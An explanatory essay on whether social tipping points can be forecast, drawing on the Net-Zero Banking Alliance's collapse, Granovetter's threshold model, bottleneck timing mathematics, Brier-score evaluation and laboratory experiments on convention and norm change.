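# Whether the Timing of Social Tipping Points Can Be Forecast

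## What a social tipping point is, and what it would mean to forecast one

A social tipping point is a state past which a change in behaviour, norms or membership continues and grows on its own. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary group of banks under the UN Environment Programme that set out in 2021 to cut the carbon footprint of its members' lending, may have passed one in the winter of 2024–25. It had 144 member banks in October 2024, according to Argus Media. On 6 December, Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024) reported that Goldman Sachs was leaving, and by early January five more of the largest American banks had left. Canada's six largest banks followed, and then European banks, according to ESG Dive (2025). AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported that the alliance shut down on 3 October 2025.

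Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling applied the expression "tipping point" to mid-twentieth-century American neighbourhoods that white residents left once the non-white share of the population passed a certain level. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made it popular in 2000, and climate researchers took it up a few years later. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) recount this history with some disapproval in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*.

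### The definition and its critics

In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature across several disciplines and identified three properties that a change must have to count as tipping: self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence.

Feedback here has a precise meaning. Let Δx be the size of a change in one round and g the loop gain, that is, how much further change each unit of change brings about in the next round:

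Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Suppose each bank that leaves an alliance causes, on average, half a bank to leave after it, a gain of 0.5. If ten banks leave for reasons of their own, five follow, then two or three, and the total settles at twenty. With a gain of 0.9, the same ten exits grow to a hundred. That would look like a collapse, but its size is still finite and proportional to the outside push, so five initial exits would have led to fifty. The change sustains itself only if the gain is 1 or more, and then it continues until members run out or something lowers the gain. Whether the gain is 0.9 or 1.1 therefore determines whether there is a tipping point, but observers can't tell which it is from the number of exits alone.

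Threshold behaviour means that a small further change in conditions produces a large shift, although earlier changes of the same size had little effect. Persistence means that the system does not return to its earlier state on its own when the original pressure eases. People may still reverse the change deliberately. Abrams and colleagues give the example of a collapsed power grid, which stays down until crews repair it. If one of the three properties is weak or missing, they call the change an important transition rather than a tipping point. Smartphone adoption does not meet their definition of a tipping point because it had network feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold.

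Tipping is harder to distinguish from ordinary diffusion than that example suggests. The same paper counts electric cars as a case of tipping and lists an S-shaped adoption curve as the evidence for a threshold. But ordinary diffusion also produces an S-curve whenever a few people adopt early, most adopt in the middle and a few hold out, so the curve alone cannot show that a threshold exists.

A threshold usually depends on a combination of conditions rather than a single number. Abrams and colleagues list six that affect the adoption of electric cars (the price gap, chargers, range, visibility among peers, incentives and the price of petrol), and adoption may tip with few chargers where petrol is expensive and subsidies are generous. In the original case, American neighbourhoods, early studies found no universal tipping point and later ones found thresholds that differed from city to city,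 according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review. Between 1970 and 2010, the link between tipping and racial attitudes weakened, while access to housing elsewhere came to matter more. Even a careful measurement of a city's threshold in 1970 would therefore have been out of date by 2010.

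Critics object that researchers now apply the term to almost any fast or large change. Kopp and colleagues doubt that one concept can teach much about ocean currents, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. They add that changes which look abrupt often have roots going back decades, so calling them tipping points wrongly attributes the effects of earlier events to the last one. Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*, reviewed 36 articles on social tipping and found mostly narrative evidence, with few observations over time and little attention to the feedbacks that hold change back. They prefer the term "tipping processes", because social systems have no single control variable and a single critical point is hard to isolate. Krueger and colleagues call abruptness neither necessary nor sufficient for a tipping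 point, and report that abruptness, irreversibility and predictability do not typically occur together.

After reviewing the literature in the natural and social sciences, Milkoreit and colleagues (2018) proposed a definition in which the change leads "inevitably" to a different state. That word seems too strong for social systems, because people can see what is happening to them and respond. Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Social tipping processes for sustainability*, quote the definition but name human agency as the main difference between social and climate tipping, because people plan, found organisations, and act to bring a change about or to stop it. In the comparison by Abrams and colleagues, social systems have the weakest thresholds of all, for much the same reason.

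These objections apply more to loose usage than to the strict definition. They are still a reason to be slow to call something a tipping point after the fact, as the bank alliance shows. The country-by-country sequence of exits fits a common shock about as well as it fits the idea that each departure made the next one easier. AFP dates the losses from Donald Trump's election victory, and Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. Bloomberg's source at Goldman pointed to a different pressure, new European reporting requirements. If every bank was responding to the same pressures and ignoring the other banks, membership would have fallen just as suddenly with a loop gain near zero. The alliance is therefore a candidate, and what follows uses it to illustrate forecasting without assuming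 that it tipped in the strict sense.

### Five things a forecaster might claim

"Could anyone have seen it coming?" runs together at least five questions. For the banks, a forecaster might have claimed:

1. that the membership was susceptible, so that a modest event could set off a run of exits;
2. that the run would happen within a stated period, say before the end of 2025;
3. that it would begin on or around a given date;
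4. that it would reach a given size, anything from a handful of American banks to the whole alliance;
5. that one particular arrangement would replace the old one, for instance looser rules, a rival club, or guidance without any members (the alliance put a version of this last option to a vote in August 2025).

A reader could have correctly made the first claim, that the American banks' commitment was fragile, years ahead. In September 2022, Bloomberg's *Banks may leave Mark Carney's climate group on legal risks* (2022) and Reuters' *Major US banks threaten to leave UN climate alliance* (2022) reported that JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Bank of America were considering leaving the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, the umbrella body for the banking alliance and similar groups, because they feared that its strict requirements exposed them to lawsuits. But a forecast that they would leave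 the banking alliance within a year would have failed, because all three were still members when Trump won more than two years later. Whether right or wrong about the timing, the forecast would not have shown whether the Canadian banks would follow.

Predicting when a system will change can be easier than predicting which state it will settle into. Iron, for example, becomes magnetic when it cools below a critical temperature that physicists know well. The metal has no preferred direction of magnetisation above that temperature and settles into one below it, but without an outside field, knowing the temperature doesn't help predict the direction. Social choices between near-equivalent options may be similar, in that one can be fairly sure a group will converge on some convention but have no idea which one.

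The claims also differ in what would prove them wrong. A claim that something is "susceptible" is hard to disprove because it can be true even if nothing happens for a decade. A claim about a period needs a rule, fixed beforehand, for what counts as the event: the first large exit, the loss of half the members, or formal closure. Even the first exit can be hard to date. ESG Dive reports that the six American banks left from late December, some weeks after Bloomberg's report on Goldman. If the change must also persist to count, a judge has to wait to see whether it lasts.

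### Before the start, and after it

A forecaster makes an ex ante prediction before the process starts, using only what could be known at that time. A prediction after onset also draws on the first part of the process. Some researchers call this peeking, which is slightly unfair because such predictions can be useful. In January 2025, after six American banks had left, further exits were much easier to predict than they would have been in 2022, and the remaining members still had months to act on the prediction.

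The two kinds of success are not interchangeable, however. By January the forecaster already knew that a run had begun, which had been most of the difficulty. The comparison group had also narrowed from all voluntary alliances to those that six of their largest members had left within weeks, and the rate of collapse in that group is presumably much higher. Anyone who tests a method only on processes that took off implicitly narrows the comparison group in the same way, and will learn little about how the method performs on alliances, protests or products that never did.

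### How to judge a forecast

A forecast should start from the base rate, which is how often this kind of event happens in comparable cases or periods. If 4 in 100 voluntary industry alliances broke up in a typical year (an invented figure), the forecast for any one of them should start at 4%, before the forecaster considers its particular circumstances. The difficulty is deciding which cases are comparable. ESG Dive counted the banking alliance as the second UN-aligned net-zero industry group to cease operations in 2025, after the asset managers' equivalent had suspended its activities. Climate alliances in that year would give a very different base rate from industry alliances in general, and calculating the two rates doesn't determine which to use.

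The hazard is the probability that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard can change while the base rate stays fixed, for instance when an election raises the pressure on members.

Calibration and discrimination describe a forecaster's record over many cases. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about a fifth of the events given a 20% probability should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases in which the event happens than to cases in which it doesn't. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster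 who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In a hypothetical set of ten alliances, two collapse within the year. Anna had given each of the ten a 20% chance of collapsing. Boris had given 60% to three of them, including the two that collapsed, and 5% to the other seven. Clara had given all ten 0%.

- Anna: (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16
- Boris: (2 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.6² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10 ≈ 0.07
- Clara: (2 × 1² + 8 × 0²) / 10 = 0.20

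Anna has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because she knows only the base rate. Boris's forecasts show some knowledge of individual alliances, despite his false alarm. Clara is right eight times out of ten, but her forecasts provide no information.

The rarer the event, the better an unskilled forecaster's Brier score looks. If 2 alliances in 100 collapse, Clara scores 0.02 by always saying no, which looks excellent, and someone who states the base rate of 2% each time scores 0.0196. A low Brier score for rare upheavals is therefore weak evidence of skill until it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate. A single forecast is even weaker evidence. If someone gave the banking alliance a 10% chance of closing in 2025 and it closed, the forecast may have been bad, or it may have been good and the one-in-ten outcome happened. Social tipping points are uncommon and differ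 a good deal from one another, so track records build up slowly.

### Why "near the threshold" is not a date

Even if a forecaster manages to establish that a population is close to its threshold, the trigger may be random. Abrams and colleagues describe this sort of tipping, in which chance disturbances push a system from one stable state into another while the underlying conditions stay the same. They add that it is not preceded by the slowing recovery that warns of some other kinds of tipping.

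An unknown threshold is different from a random outcome. Kopp and colleagues draw this distinction for the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that one review estimated, with low confidence, would tip somewhere between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of global warming. The range may be this wide simply because scientists don't know enough yet, in which case better research would narrow it. But in some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run and persists in another under identical emissions. If the real circulation behaves this way, there is no single warming threshold for better measurements to find.

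Suppose a forecaster knows for certain that a population is susceptible and that each month brings a 5% chance of a sufficient trigger. The chance of tipping within a year is then 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The average wait is 20 months, but there is about a 10% chance that the population tips in the first two months and about a 10% chance that it still hasn't tipped after 45. Even with the monthly chance known exactly, the best forecast of the date is a window of more than three and a half years, and a fifth of cases fall outside it. If two years pass without tipping, the chance for the following year is still 46%, because the monthly chance doesn't rise with time.

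Real forecasters don't know whether the population is susceptible, so each month without an event is evidence that it isn't. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking it equally likely that the population has a 5% chance of tipping each month and that it is not susceptible at all. After two years without an event, the forecaster should put the probability that it is susceptible at about 23%. This is a problem if the population is in fact susceptible, because it will look safer each month until it tips.

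The 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe were somewhat like this. They surprised leaders, participants and observers, and Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) attributes the surprise to the gap between what people privately wanted and what they showed in public. Citizens who disliked their governments hid it, and so misled one another about how many of them there were. Opposition could grow explosively if enough people lost their fear, but even those who would take part could not tell how close that point was. Forecasters therefore knew neither what people privately wanted nor what would trigger open opposition, and learning the first would not have told them the second.

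Some triggers have known dates, though. The American election of November 2024 was scheduled long before anyone knew its result. A forecaster in 2022 could not have said when the American banks would leave, but could have made the conditional claim that several would leave within three months of the election if a president hostile to climate policy won. That claim would have come true, and making it would have required knowing how susceptible the banks were, but not predicting who would win.

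## How a distribution of personal thresholds produces sudden change

Calling the American banks susceptible in 2022 is a claim about how many departures each would have needed to see before leaving too. The model behind this idea dates from the 1970s. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose the same way or differently. His opening example was ice hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. Another of his examples was joining a coalition whose members restrain themselves. In many such cases, a group has two stable outcomes, in which either nobody or everybody takes part, and it can stay stuck in the worse one because nobody wants to move first.

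For most of his paper Schelling assumed that people are all alike. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built his model on the differences between them. He defined a person's threshold as the share of the group that the person would have to see join before joining too. Let r(t) be the share taking part in round t, and let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. Everyone whose threshold has been met takes part in the next round, so

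r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

Anyone who knows F and the starting point can work out the outcome by repeating this step until r stops changing.

### One person in a hundred

Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1 and needs to see one other rioter, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the person with threshold 2. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

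If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. A gap higher in the sequence stops the riot later. If the person with threshold 50 had a threshold of 51 instead, 50 people would riot.

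Even a forecaster who knew the threshold of everyone in a city could not predict what a particular crowd would do. Suppose 1% of residents have each threshold from 0 to 99, and 100 residents gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of such crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half of all crowds therefore end with no rioters or one, only because of who happened to turn up.

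Forecasters can sensibly estimate how often a city will have riots even when they can say little about whether a particular crowd will riot. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 90% chance of avoiding one, but a city with ten gatherings has only a 35% chance, even if its residents are no angrier. Granovetter offered this as a possible reason why American cities with larger black populations had more disorders in the 1960s.

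### Where the curve crosses the diagonal

The evenly spaced crowd is an extreme case, and a graph helps with more realistic ones. The horizontal axis shows current participation and the vertical axis shows participation in the next round. F is a rising curve, and the two levels are equal along the diagonal. Participation grows where the curve lies above the diagonal, because more people are willing to take part than are doing so. It shrinks where the curve lies below, if people are free to stop. Each crossing is an equilibrium, where participation stays the same.

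An equilibrium is stable if the slope of F there, which is the loop gain from the previous section, is below 1, because disturbances then die away. If the slope is above 1, disturbances grow and the equilibrium is unstable. An unstable equilibrium marks the critical mass. A group slightly below it shrinks, while a group slightly above it draws in others until participation reaches the next stable equilibrium. In some of Schelling's cases, a coalition can be large enough to make its own members better off but too small to draw in everyone else, so a coalition's survival does not show that it has reached critical mass.

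Granovetter then gave the crowd normally distributed thresholds, with most people near the average and fewer towards the extremes. He kept the average at 25% and varied the spread (the standard deviation). With a spread of 10 percentage points, the curve crosses the diagonal at about 1%, 14% and almost 100%. Without coordination, the crowd settles at about one rioter, but 15 people who agreed to start together would set off everyone else. With a spread of 12, the lower two crossings are at about 4% and 9%. They meet at about 6% when the spread reaches roughly 12.2. With any wider spread, the curve stays above the diagonal there, so participation keeps growing until almost everyone has joined. A slight change in spread therefore moves the outcome from about six rioters to nearly 100, with no change in the average threshold.

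The wider spread triggers sudden change because it gives more people thresholds low enough to start it. It also gives more people high thresholds, but most of them join once nearly everyone else has. Granovetter thought sociologists would usually miss a cause this small because they looked for explanations in averages. Krueger and colleagues still present the model as a formal account of how individual choices add up to abrupt changes in technology use and social norms.

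The jump from almost nobody acting to almost everybody acting results partly from the assumed distribution of thresholds. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) calls such all-or-nothing results unrealistic, and so divides people into those certain to act, those certain not to, and those whose choice depends on others. How far a change spreads then depends largely on how many people would never join, a number that a forecaster could get wrong even after predicting the tipping point correctly.

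Real people also don't follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds of 100 at Granovetter's critical point, where thresholds had an average of 25 and a spread of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds tipped and the rest stalled. When people sometimes acted too early or failed to act, with an average error rate of about 3%, the outcome became more predictable, and every crowd tipped within 25 rounds.

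This should reassure forecasters only partly. Averaged over a crowd, this noise has about the same effect as widening the spread of thresholds from 12.2 to 15, well past the point where the crossings merge. It seems to have moved the crowds away from the critical point, and other crowds are now near it. Macy and Evtushenko found a second region, among crowds that would reliably have failed to tip without noise, where some now tipped and others did not. In groups of ten, noise removed little of the unpredictability.

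### How long the change takes

Once the curve has cleared the diagonal, the crowd will tip, but it may take a long time. The number of people who join in each round equals the gap between the curve and the diagonal, so participation grows slowly where the two almost touch.

Let d be the narrowest gap, y the distance of participation from that point, and a a measure of how sharply the curve bends away from the diagonal on either side. Near the narrowest point, each round adds about d + ay². Writing x for ay and e for ad gives a standard equation:

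dx/dt = e + x²

The solution is a tangent curve, which starts steeply, flattens out and then shoots upwards. The time it takes to go from far below the bottleneck to far above it is

T = π / √e

For e = 0.01 this is about 31 time units, and for e = 0.0025 it is about 63. A forecaster who misjudges e by a factor of four will therefore misjudge the time by a factor of two, expecting the change too early if the estimate of e is too high and too late if it is too low. The same inverse square-root law holds when change happens in rounds, as in Granovetter's model, according to *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021).

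In the crowd with normally distributed thresholds, a is about 6.3 near the merger, which gives a gap of 0.16% of the population in the 31-round case and 0.04% in the 63-round case. In a crowd of 10,000, this means that at the slowest point 16 people join per round in the first case and 4 in the second. The threshold spreads in the two cases differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Participation takes about half of the 31 rounds to rise from 4.6% to 7.8%. During those rounds, an observer would think the movement had stalled at around 6%. A population just short of the merger would look the same, but it really has stalled. Growth becomes unmistakable only after most of the 31 rounds have passed.

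The square-root law also assumes that F is smooth and curves away from the diagonal quadratically where the two nearly touch. *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (Kuehn, 2008) derives the delay for other shapes. If F follows the diagonal more closely there, so that x⁴ replaces x² in the equation, the delay grows as e to the power −3/4, and a fourfold error in e changes the forecast by a factor of 2.8. If F has a sharp corner there, the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/e. A forecaster would therefore need to know the local shape of F as well as the size of the gap.

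Conditions rarely stay fixed while a population passes through the bottleneck. *Predictability of escape for a stochastic saddle-node bifurcation* (2017) analyses a system subject to small random shocks as its conditions drift steadily through the merger. When the shocks are weak, the system usually escapes after the merger. If e rises by c each round, the delay without shocks is about 2.34 divided by the cube root of c, which is 50 rounds for c = 0.0001 and 32 rounds for c = 0.0004. This makes forecasting somewhat easier, because a fourfold error in c changes the forecast delay by a factor of only 1.6. But the forecaster has to know when the population passed the merger, and nothing conspicuous happens at that moment.

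Timing is much harder to forecast just before the merger, when a critical mass still exists and only a run of chance events can carry the group past it. In *Timing and Shape of Stochastic Autocatalytic Burst Formation* (2019), the average wait grows exponentially with the distance to the merger raised to the power 3/2, so quadrupling the distance multiplies the exponent by eight. Misjudging the distance by that much can turn an expected wait of months into one of decades.

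### How precisely the thresholds would have to be known

A forecaster could try to distinguish the 31-round case from the 63-round case by asking people about their thresholds. The two cases differ by 0.12% of the population at the bottleneck. A survey with a standard error half that size would need about 160,000 randomly chosen respondents, all of whom knew their thresholds and reported them honestly. A far smaller survey could show that the spread of thresholds was around 12 rather than 5. The forecaster could then call the population susceptible to sudden change, but would have far too little information to predict the date.

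Chance in who belongs to the group also limits forecasts. If 10,000 people are drawn at random from a larger population whose thresholds are known exactly, the share with thresholds low enough to act at the bottleneck will typically be off by about 0.24 percentage points, twice the difference between the two cases. Larger populations help, but slowly. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) traces the departures from the smooth model to fluctuations in a zone around the bottleneck. The zone's width shrinks with the cube root of the population, so a thousand times as many people make it only ten times narrower. In an alliance of 144 banks, the 0.12-point difference between the two cases is less than one bank, so the smooth formula is no use and a forecaster would have to know each bank's threshold.

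Knowing some people's thresholds can help predict how large a cascade will become. In *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents*, Ormerod and Evans (2010) simulated cascades among 1,000 people linked in networks and tried to predict their final size from a few facts about the starters and their immediate contacts. These facts explained 22–35% of the variation on average, depending on the type of network, and almost all the useful information was about thresholds rather than the number of connections. Adding the thresholds of people one step further out raised the range to 32–46%. However, Ormerod and Evans chose those people by looking at who had switched in the first round, so some of that gain is closer to predicting the size of a cascade that has already started. They also knew the exact thresholds, which nobody does outside a simulation.

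In an early test described by Granovetter, David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He inferred each woman's threshold from how many others had adopted before her, and used 18 of the villages to estimate how thresholds depended on personal characteristics. He then predicted thresholds in the other five villages and used them to predict adoption. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary regression. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right.

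This suggests that rough estimates of thresholds may be good enough where equilibria are stable. But it isn't a clean test of prediction in advance, because some of the characteristics could only have been measured after adoption had begun, and were so closely tied to the thresholds that they explained little. The order in which people adopt is also a poor guide to their thresholds if they would have acted at that time anyway. In Granovetter's example, borrowed from Max Weber, people who put up their umbrellas at the same time when a shower begins are mostly responding to the rain, not to one another. Thresholds inferred from the order in which the banks left may be wrong for the same reason.

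Asking people for their thresholds in advance does not easily solve the problem, because people who fear the consequences of dissent hide the preferences on which their thresholds depend, as Kuran argued about eastern Europe. Others have no threshold to report yet. For example, a bank whose board has never discussed leaving an alliance may work out how many departures would make it leave only after the first rival has left. Granovetter held that a person's threshold is not fixed from one riot to the next, because it depends on the costs and benefits of each situation, and the arrival of police can change it during a riot. A published forecast might also change people's thresholds.

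## Laboratory groups whose tipping was predicted in advance

Experimenters can set the payoffs that largely determine people's thresholds, so they don't have to ask people what their thresholds are. Two experiments have used this control to predict which groups would tip.

### A committed minority of one in four

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round the software paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the face. Each earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Then a minority who worked for the researchers began typing a different name and kept to it until the end.

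The prediction came from a simple model in which each person remembers the last M names heard from partners and uses the most common one. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) estimates M from earlier experiments on the same website. With M set to 12, the model correctly predicted about 80% of people's choices.

Let C be the committed share of the group, b the share using the new name, and P(b) the chance that the new name makes up most of the last M names a person has heard, with a coin toss to settle ties. Leaving chance fluctuations aside, b is steady when

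b = C + (1 − C) × P(b)

As in Granovetter's model, the solutions lie where a curve crosses the diagonal, but this model adds a committed minority. While C is small, one solution has a low value of b, and the new name stays rare. For M = 12, that solution disappears when C reaches about 24%, and the new name takes over. The researchers' simulations of 1,000 people gave a threshold of 24.2%.

They tested this with five pairs of groups. In each pair, the committed minority made up less than 25% of one group and 25% to 31% of the other. In the final round, an average of 6% of the other members used the new name in the groups below 25%, compared with 72% to 100% in the groups at or above 25%. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

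The researchers made this prediction before the experiment, and it could have failed, as did a rival theory that put the critical share at 10%. But they tested no shares between 21% and 25%, so a model that predicted 22% would have fit the results just as well.

The 24.2% threshold also assumes about 1,000 interactions per person, but the real trials averaged 45 rounds. The threshold is less precise over periods that short. The model leaves the outcome uncertain for any minority between about 20% and 30%, partly because groups just past the tipping point move slowly through the bottleneck described in the previous section.

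### A norm that most people had stopped wanting

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, left it to the participants to start the change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most with 20 members, who met in random pairs and chose blue or green. An earlier draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), gives the payoffs. A member received 30 points for choosing their preferred colour and 20 for the other. If two partners chose different colours, each lost 4 points for every member of the society who had chosen the opposite colour. Everyone preferred blue at first, and every society settled on it. In each later round, each member who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of switching permanently to preferring green. Everyone knew this, so by the last of the 31 rounds they knew that almost all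 of them would be better off with green.

The tipping threshold follows from these numbers. Let q be the share of the other 19 members who choose green. Someone who prefers green and chooses it will meet a blue partner with probability 1 − q, and will then lose 4 × 19 × (1 − q) points. Someone who prefers green but chooses blue gives up 10 points for certain, and loses 4 × 19 × q points with probability q. The two choices are equally good when

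76(1 − q)² − 76q² = 10

q = 0.5 − 0.5 × 10/76 ≈ 43%

Once 43% have moved to green, anyone who prefers green gains by following, even if they can't influence others. Raising the reward for choosing green to 50 points lowers the threshold to 30%. Cutting the penalty to 1 point per person lowers it to 23.7%, which the 2020 paper reports as 23%.

Somebody still has to go first and lose points by doing so. In the model, people do this if they believe their own move will bring the change forward by enough rounds. If this belief averages one round, with a standard deviation of one, about 30% of those who prefer green would go first at a tipping threshold of 30%, about 9% at 35%, and almost nobody at 43%. The model therefore predicts that societies will almost always change if their tipping threshold is below 35%, and that the chance falls quickly to zero above it.

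| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
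| Immediate feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Andreoni and colleagues report that the model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of societies, which means 23 of the 24 in the first four rows. The exception was a society with a threshold of 23% that stayed with blue. Half of the 24 societies changed, so forecasting that base rate for each one would have given a Brier score of 0.25, while the model's yes-or-no predictions score 0.04. However, they estimated the beliefs used in the model's curve from the same results they compare it with. As a stricter check, they estimated the beliefs from half of the conditions, and the model still predicted the others well.

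The 35% cut-off did poorly in the last five rows. It predicted that none of those 30 societies would change, but 16 did. Across all 54 societies, it was right for 37, or 69%. (The count may be slightly off, since VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later column on the same experiment, attributes ten changes to the poll and the information rather than nine.) Andreoni and colleagues expected the poll and the information to work best, because they help people form the same expectations at the same time. But they inferred how far expectations had shifted only from the results. Someone who knew every payoff, but not what members expected of one another, would have been wrong about roughly half of these 30 societies.

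The threshold could also change during the game. When members set the penalty for one another, those who still preferred blue began by setting it high. Many who preferred green then raised it too, apparently to avoid a messy transition, which helped preserve a norm they no longer wanted.

The 96% refers to whether a society had changed by the last five rounds. This is a forecast for a stated period, and it does not predict the round in which a society would tip.

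### Same payoffs, different labels

Knowing the payoffs is not enough to predict tipping if people also care about something the experimenter has left out. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (2022), Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran a similar game around the 2020 American election, in groups of about 12 that were either all Democrats or all Republicans. Partners received 200 points each if they made the same choice and 50 each if they didn't. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers offered half of its members 350 points for choosing the other, whatever their partners did.

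Based on the payoffs alone, every group should have tipped. The half with the new offer did better by switching at once. The rest did better by switching once more than half of their possible partners had switched, and in a group of 12, six switchers are 55% of the 11 people each other member can meet. In 35 groups, the options had the neutral labels @ and #, and by the final round about 94% of those with the offer and 76% of those without it were choosing the new option.

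In the other 33 groups, the buttons showed pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden. Every group settled on its own party's candidate, so switching meant clicking on the opponent. With the same payoffs as before, about 66% of those with the offer switched, as did 22% of the others. So only a third of the group had switched because of the offer, well short of the half that the remaining members needed to see. These groups did not return to the old norm either, but kept disagreeing and losing money until the game ended.

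Ehret and colleagues had suspected beforehand that identity would make people resist switching, and some of that resistance could be measured in advance. People who had reported stronger partisan feelings when they signed up were less likely to switch, but only in the groups with political pictures. A forecaster could have used those reports, but would have had to know that the pictures mattered.

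Differences between people don't always hinder tipping. In Granovetter's crowd, a wider spread of thresholds made tipping easier. Ehret and colleagues note that when an intervention reaches only about 10% of people, a moderate dislike of the other group may even help to unsettle the old norm. The effect of these differences depends on where the reluctant people are in the distribution and whether the intervention relies on them.

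### Conventions among AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with 24 agents run by a large language model. They tried four models and gave each agent a memory of its last five interactions. As with people, populations settled on a shared name, and a large enough committed minority could overturn it.

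Under Centola and colleagues' rule, a memory of five would give a critical share of about 17%, whichever name was established first. Among the AI agents, the critical share depended on which name that was. Populations starting from scratch settled on one of the two names more often than the other, and replacing that name took a larger minority. The strength of this preference varied widely between models.

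Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this. They showed no preference between the two names in their first interaction and developed one only by the third, because they responded differently to the same history when the names were swapped. In one example, an agent chose the first name 85% of the time after a certain history, but chose the second name only 45% of the time after the swapped version. Ashery and colleagues do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people. Still, if members of a human group also acquire preferences by interacting, a survey taken beforehand would miss those preferences.

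### Is 25% a general constant?

The experimenters titled their popular article *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*, but they warn in their research paper that 25% "is not expected to be a universal value". In their model, the critical share rises from just over 10% when people remember four interactions to about 40% when they remember 100. If people value the new option twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough. Field estimates vary even more. Ashery and colleagues cite studies that suggest 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership, and others in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off linguistic and social changes.

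These percentages also measure different things, so averaging them or choosing whichever is closest to the case at hand would make no sense. Centola and colleagues' 25% includes only people who will never give in. At the tipping point in their model, about 32% of the group is using the new name, because some of the others are trying it too. Andreoni and colleagues' 43% includes everyone who has abandoned the norm, for whatever reason. Their 35% is the highest such threshold that a society is likely to reach unaided.

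The run of exits from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance was under way after six of its 144 members, or about 4%, had left. Those six were among the largest members, so this doesn't refute the experiment. But anyone waiting for a quarter of the members, or 36 banks, to leave would have noticed the run far too late.

### What the laboratory provides

The alliance did resemble the experiments in having a known list of members. Centola and colleagues think their results may apply best inside organisations, where it is clear who belongs. When public opinion or language changes, it is often unclear whom to count, and people enter and leave the population during the change.

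Choices are sometimes also visible outside the laboratory. News outlets report an exit from an alliance, but usually not a board's discussion about leaving. Visibility may help a forecaster without making the change more likely. In five of the six societies with immediate feedback, blue survived, and members tried to abandon it less often than in the baseline, perhaps because they saw sooner that almost everyone else was still choosing it.

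Repeated rounds are harder to find outside the laboratory. In the naming game, people could try the new name, lose ten cents and go back. A bank that leaves an alliance can't easily rejoin the following week, so a forecaster has few small moves from which to estimate how it responds to others. The game also had a minority that never gave up, because its members worked for the researchers. Most of the students in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment who started a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, even when the change succeeded. Outside the laboratory, a forecaster has to predict both how many such people there are and whether they will persist.

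Known payoffs are probably the hardest condition to meet outside the laboratory, where nobody announces them and they can change overnight. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshakes, which became inappropriate when Covid-19 arrived.

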